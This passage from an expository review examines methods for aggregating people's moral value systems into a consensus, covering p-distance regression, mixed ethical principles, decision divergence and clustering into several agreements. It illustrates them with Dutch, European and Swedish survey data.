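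The 2024 article defines the limit point by how little the p-distance changes from one p to the next, so the consensus there isn't necessarily close to the egalitarian one. In the Dutch rankings, where the limit point is 13, cost-effectiveness still has a clear lead at p = 10 but none at infinity.

### When several answers are equally good

Adil and colleagues note that the regression problem has a single solution when p is strictly between 1 and infinity. When p is 1 or infinity, there can be many, and the European results seem to contain examples of both.

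The two value papers use the same survey data but report different egalitarian figures for non-religious citizens' judgement of divorce, 0.234 in 2022 and 0.159 in 2024, and neither explains the difference. The table of countries in the 2022 paper suggests that both are correct. At p = ∞ the method minimises the largest residual across *all* the judgements. The widest disagreement is about adoption among non-religious citizens, where Iceland has 0.70 and Azerbaijan −0.85, so any consensus is at least 0.775 from one of them. For divorce, the same citizens' judgements range only from −0.45 in Armenia to 0.76 in Sweden, and any consensus figure between −0.015 and 0.325 keeps every country within 0.775. All of these figures are therefore equally good by the method's criterion.

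Religious citizens' judgement of divorce can similarly take any value from −0.215 to 0.275. In the norm calculation, permitting divorce would score −0.13 if both groups' judgements took their lowest possible values, and 0.30 if both took their highest. The egalitarian principle therefore does not determine whether this imaginary Europe should permit divorce.

A natural way to break these ties is to put each entry midway between its extremes. The consensus approaches those midpoints as p grows, and the 2024 figures are all close to them. Linares and Romero had a related problem in their Spanish study. The solution that did best for the worst-off group was inefficient, so they also gave some weight to total disagreement.

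At p = 1 the problem arises with an even number of equally weighted individuals, because any figure between the middle two is a median. Among the 34 countries, the middle two preferences for religiosity are Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51. The reported 0.504 puts religiosity narrowly first, but 0.49 would fit the data equally well and put permissiveness first.

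## What if people disagree about the ethical principle, or no single consensus fits?

So far, whoever runs the calculation picks one ethical principle p for everybody. But people who disagree about values may also disagree about the principle. Some may want the compromise that suits most people, while others may want one that isn't very far from anyone's view. Bistaffa's 2023 paper with Francisco Salas-Molina and Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar addresses this by using several principles in one calculation.

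### Mixing principles

Salas-Molina and colleagues give the example of a city that has to choose between a car park and a bike lane. If most residents drive, the utilitarian principle favours the car park. The egalitarian principle favours the bike lane, because the authors take cyclists to be the worst-off group. To give both principles a say, they look for the consensus R that solves

minimise Σ λ_p × U_p(R), summed over every principle p in a chosen set.

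U_p(R) is the p-distance between R and everyone's judgements. The non-negative number λ_p is the importance of principle p, and could be the size of the group that supports the principle.

This sum is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. It is convex because every p-distance is, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function. A consensus with a smaller sum than all its near neighbours therefore has the smallest sum overall. Standard solvers can handle the problem as long as any extra constraints are convex too. One such constraint requires the positions in a consensus ranking of five options to add up to 15, as the numbers 1 to 5 do.

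But simply adding the distances doesn't work, because they are on different scales. In the authors' test case, the lowest possible total of all residuals is 184.17, and the lowest possible value of the largest residual is 4. When they gave p = 1 and p = ∞ equal importance, the result was the same as for p = 1 alone, because moving to a consensus that lowers the largest residual by 2, from 6 to 4, adds about 14 to the total. The imbalance grows with the population. If ten identical people replaced each participant, the total would be ten times as large and the largest residual would stay the same.

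Their correction divides each distance by η_p, the best value it can reach when p is the only principle:

minimise Σ U_p(R) / η_p.

The p = 1 consensus now scores 184.17/184.17 + 6/4 = 2.5. The alternative scores about 1.07 + 1 = 2.07, so it wins.

The corrected formula has no λ in it, so every principle counts equally. Multiplying each term by its λ would make it possible to favour one principle again, but the authors don't test this. The correction also doesn't guarantee a result midway between the principles. For the five residents who rated cycling in a park, the consensus was 0.6 at p = 1 and −0.05 at p = ∞, and the corrected mix of the two is 0.5. The largest residual is 1.40 with the mix, compared with 1.50 at p = 1 and 0.85 at p = ∞.

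### Seven recreationists and a forest

The test case comes from a forest plan in Lycksele, Sweden. Interviewers asked seven recreationists to compare the importance of five criteria, two at a time. Salas-Molina and colleagues combined the answers under every mix of p = 1, 2 and ∞:

| Principles | Plain addition: mean / largest residual | Corrected: mean / largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 / 6.00 | 1.05 / 6.00 |
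| 2 | 1.20 / 4.57 | 1.20 / 4.57 |
| ∞ | 3.03 / 4.00 | 3.03 / 4.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.05 / 6.00 | 1.10 / 5.78 |
| 1 and ∞ | 1.05 / 6.00 | 1.13 / 4.00 |
| 2 and ∞ | 1.21 / 4.00 | 1.21 / 4.00 |
| 1, 2 and ∞ | 1.05 / 6.00 | 1.15 / 4.00 |

Plain addition fails only in the mixes that include p = 1. The correction fixes all three of them.

Protecting outliers may raise the mean residual much less than the row for p = ∞ suggests. In that row the mean almost triples, to 3.03, but the corrected mix of 1 and ∞ has the same largest residual, 4, with a mean of only 1.13. Both solutions are therefore optimal at p = ∞, and the solver probably just happened to return one with a higher mean. This is an inference, which the authors do not discuss. If it is right, reducing the largest residual from 6 to 4 raises the mean by about 8%, and anyone who wants the egalitarian result should mix in a second principle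 to break the ties.

The consensus can also contradict itself. The judgements are ratios, so someone who thinks criterion A is five times as important as B has 5 in one cell of their table and 1/5 in the opposite cell. The paper's constraints for such data only keep the consensus within a range, and do not force opposite cells to be reciprocals. Suppose one person rates A against B as 5 and another as 1/5. At p = 2, both cells average 2.6, which would make A 2.6 times as important as B and B 2.6 times as important as A. Combining the logarithms of the ratios would avoid this.

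Bistaffa and his co-authors admit that values of p other than 1, 2 and ∞ are hard to interpret. They find the importance weights λ easier to explain and to vary. In the forest case, they conclude that any p of 3 or more gives much the same result as ∞. They warn that other data might behave differently, as the Dutch energy rankings do.

### Two meanings of a social weight

Social weights survive at p = ∞ in the multi-principle paper, unlike in the value-system papers by Lera-Leri and colleagues. Suppose a group with a weight of 3 rates an action at 0.8, and a group with a weight of 1 rates it at −0.8:

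| p | Value-system papers | Multi-principle paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| ∞ | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The value-system version makes sense if weights count people. At p = 2, merging three people who each have a weight of 1 and a rating of 0.8 into one group with a weight of 3 doesn't change the consensus. In the multi-principle version, the same merger would move the consensus from 0.40 to 0.64. The multi-principle version makes more sense if a weight measures how much is at stake for someone, such as a person who lives beside the forest. Population figures, which the European study uses as weights, fit the value-system version.

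### Can each person have their own principle?

Salas-Molina and colleagues present their formula as a way for each stakeholder to choose a principle, but it does this only indirectly, because it applies every principle to everybody's judgements. The weight λ can show how much support a principle has, but not who supports it. If one of the five residents is an egalitarian, the result is the same whether that person is the only opponent of cycling or one of its supporters. All three authors also co-wrote the 2024 article on value systems, which still lists letting individuals choose their own principle as future work and suggests this may need new mathematical tools.

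It isn't obvious what applying one's own principle would mean, because p is about how to distribute disagreement across a whole group. Perhaps each person could calculate the compromise they think is right for everyone, but an official would then need a principle for combining those compromises.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri try to avoid this problem in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*. They start from how strongly each participant prefers utilitarianism or egalitarianism, and combine these preferences repeatedly, raising p from 1 in steps of 0.1 until the result hardly changes. They average the results to get a single p, which they use to combine people's values. They concede that the stopping point still introduces some bias.

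They tested this on European Social Survey data from 2016, treating each of 23 countries as one participant. The values were traditionalism and hedonism, and the derived p was 2.5. Each country's vote went to whichever of five consensuses was closest to its own values. The new method got 10 votes, the transition point between utilitarian and egalitarian got 7, and the multi-principle method got 1. The order was different for median residuals, which were 0.114 for the new method, 0.076 for the multi-principle method and 0.062 for the transition point.

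These votes don't show that anyone would accept the principle, since they measure only closeness to each country's values. The data on principles are also weak. Trevorrow and Ajmeri counted people as egalitarians if they agreed that a fair society has small differences in living standards. That is a view about incomes, not about how to merge moral judgements, and they acknowledge that the question was not designed for this purpose. When they replaced the answers with artificial ones, their method won the most votes in only one of eight scenarios, the one where each country's principle strongly suited its values.

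### Would the consensus make the decisions people want?

In *Finding Our Moral Values* (2025), Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso make several objections to the regression method as a whole. Marc Serramia also co-wrote the 2022 paper that introduced the method. The 2025 paper is mainly about participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Only about 6.5% of Parisians voted in their city's 2023 round, and low turnout tends to favour wealthier residents. A value system that represented the whole city could help correct that bias.

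One objection is that the method needs too much data. A city would have to know how every resident interprets and ranks each value, and governments usually have limited information even about the rankings. The European study supports this objection, since it covered only two values and used national averages.

Abia Alonso and colleagues also object that the method is not tailored to any particular decision. They accept that a small municipality could use it cheaply and get a good enough result. But for important decisions, they want some assurance that the consensus will lead to choices similar to those people would make from their own values. The regression method doesn't provide this. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben both favoured cycling in the park, for opposite reasons, but their averaged value system was indifferent to it.

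They propose a criterion called minimal decision divergence, which measures how far apart two value systems are by how much the resulting decisions differ. In a participatory budget, each resident's value system would produce a list of projects to fund, and the best consensus would be the value system whose list was closest to everyone's. For Ana and Ben, any value system that favours cycling would be a perfect consensus.

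This would solve the problem of unwanted decisions, but it would also make Ana's own value system a perfect consensus for the two of them, even though Ben disagrees with every number in it. If only the decisions matter, it might be simpler to combine them directly. The value system would still be useful for explaining a decision, but Ben would not accept the explanation. The criterion is also only a proposal so far, and the paper gives no algorithm or test for it.

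Their other complaint is that the method's inventors did not study its ethical properties. Lera-Leri and colleagues had partly anticipated this in 2024, saying they chose their distance function partly because earlier researchers had studied its properties, which include anonymity (it makes no difference who holds which view) and neutrality (no option gets special treatment). Abia, Serramia and Alonso reply in *Finding our common moral values* (2025), a longer draft of the guidelines, that the method has some of these classic properties, but only "in very special cases", and that combining value systems requires new properties.

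The critics seem to be right. Anonymity clearly holds when everyone has the same social weight, but unanimity, which the 2024 article names as a desirable property, can fail at p = ∞. Suppose everyone rates one action at 0.4, while their ratings of another range from −0.8 to 0.8. The largest residual can't be less than 0.8, so any consensus value from −0.4 upwards is equally good for the first action. The consensus could then be negative for an action that everyone likes. Choosing the midpoint of each range would prevent this, but it wouldn't help Ana and Ben, whose unanimous support for an *action* can disappear even at p = 2, where the solution is unique.

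### Several agreements instead of one

If people interpret a value in opposite ways, an average may represent nobody. Abia Alonso and colleagues use gun control as an example, because some people think guns threaten security and others think they provide it. One of their suggestions is to split the value into "public security" and "personal security", so that the disagreement is about priorities instead. Another is to group people with similar interpretations and compute a consensus for each group.

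The second idea already appears in the 2023 paper that Bistaffa co-wrote with Liscio and colleagues, and the 2024 article describes a plan to find communities with similar value systems, compute a consensus for each, and then combine those. The last step would need care, because the result depends on how the communities are weighted. At p = 2, if each community's weight is its size, the final result is the average of the whole population, so dividing people into communities makes no difference. If all communities have equal weight, a community of three people counts as much as one of 700.

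Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues stop before that last step and keep the separate agreements. In their 2026 method, each person has a value system and two limits, one for how far a group's interpretations may be from their own and one for how far its priorities may be. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. It links any two people whose value systems are closer than both of their limits allow.
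2. Each person's value system moves a little towards those of the people they are linked to, while a second force pulls it back towards its starting point.
3. Links form or break as the distances change, and the steps repeat until each connected group has settled on one value system.

Each group gets the value system that gives its members the highest total utility. To calculate a person's utility, each gap is divided by 1 minus the weight the person gives that value, then squared, and the sum of the squares is made negative. A gap of 1 on safety therefore lowers utility by (1/0.4)² = 6.25 for someone who gives safety a weight of 0.6, but by only about 1.56 for someone who gives it 0.2. This improves on the regression method, which ignores people's priorities when it combines their interpretations.

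The limits may not protect people as well as they seem to. The formulas compare people's current positions, which move during the calculation, rather than their original ones. A series of small moves could therefore take someone further from their starting point than their limit allows. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also say that the limits implement minimal decision divergence, but similar value systems can still lead to different decisions, as in the example with three norms.

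They tested the method on the same Dutch consultation and European survey as Lera-Leri and colleagues, with slightly larger samples. Nobody had told them how far they were willing to compromise, so they gave everyone the same limits, based on the quartiles of the distances between participants:

| Limits | Groups among 876 Dutch participants | Groups among 36 countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
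| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | not tested |

With the tightest limits, most of the Dutch groups were very small, many with only one member. The authors prefer the median, which gives nearly the same range of utilities with far fewer groups.

They report substantially higher individual utilities than under the regression method. In the European case, even two agreements greatly narrowed the spread. But they use the new method's own utility measure, which the method maximises within each group. Agreements for smaller groups of similar people will also fit their members more closely, almost by definition. They compared their results only with the regression method at p = 1 and p = ∞. A comparison with p = 2, which also minimises squared gaps, would have shown how much of the improvement came from having several groups. Bistaffa does not appear to have published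 a reply to this paper or to the 2025 guidelines.

One of the two European groups is mostly Eastern, but includes Italy and Portugal, and puts religiosity first. The other is mostly Western and puts permissiveness first. One agreement rates adoption by same-sex couples at −0.62 for religiosity and −0.38 for permissiveness, and the other rates it at 0.11 and 0.32. The paper attributes the higher ratings to the religious group, but the labels seem to be swapped, since the countries where religion matters most, such as Georgia, gave some of the lowest ratings.

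If so, the norm-scoring method would recommend prohibiting divorce in the Eastern group, where the ratings are −0.37 and 0.15. The single consensus for all of Europe, with countries weighted by population, favoured permitting divorce at every p reported. A minority inside a group, such as non-religious people in the Eastern countries, can therefore be worse off under separate agreements than under one agreement for everybody.

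Several agreements also don't settle a decision that must be the same for everyone. One of the eight Dutch groups ranks becoming a major energy supplier first, and another ranks it last. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest the municipality could adopt different policies in different areas, which would work only if people with similar values live near each other.

Two of the same researchers have worked on another approach, which doesn't fix the priorities among values. *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty* (López-García, Criado and Such, 2026) builds on methods that calculate the lowest and highest score an action can get over a range of weights. In the three-norm example, if safety's weight can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, norm A scores between 0.02 and 0.28, B between 0.24 and 0.26, and C between 0.24 and 0.46. An official could enact B whatever the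 weights, and would need to settle the disagreement about priorities only to choose between A and C.
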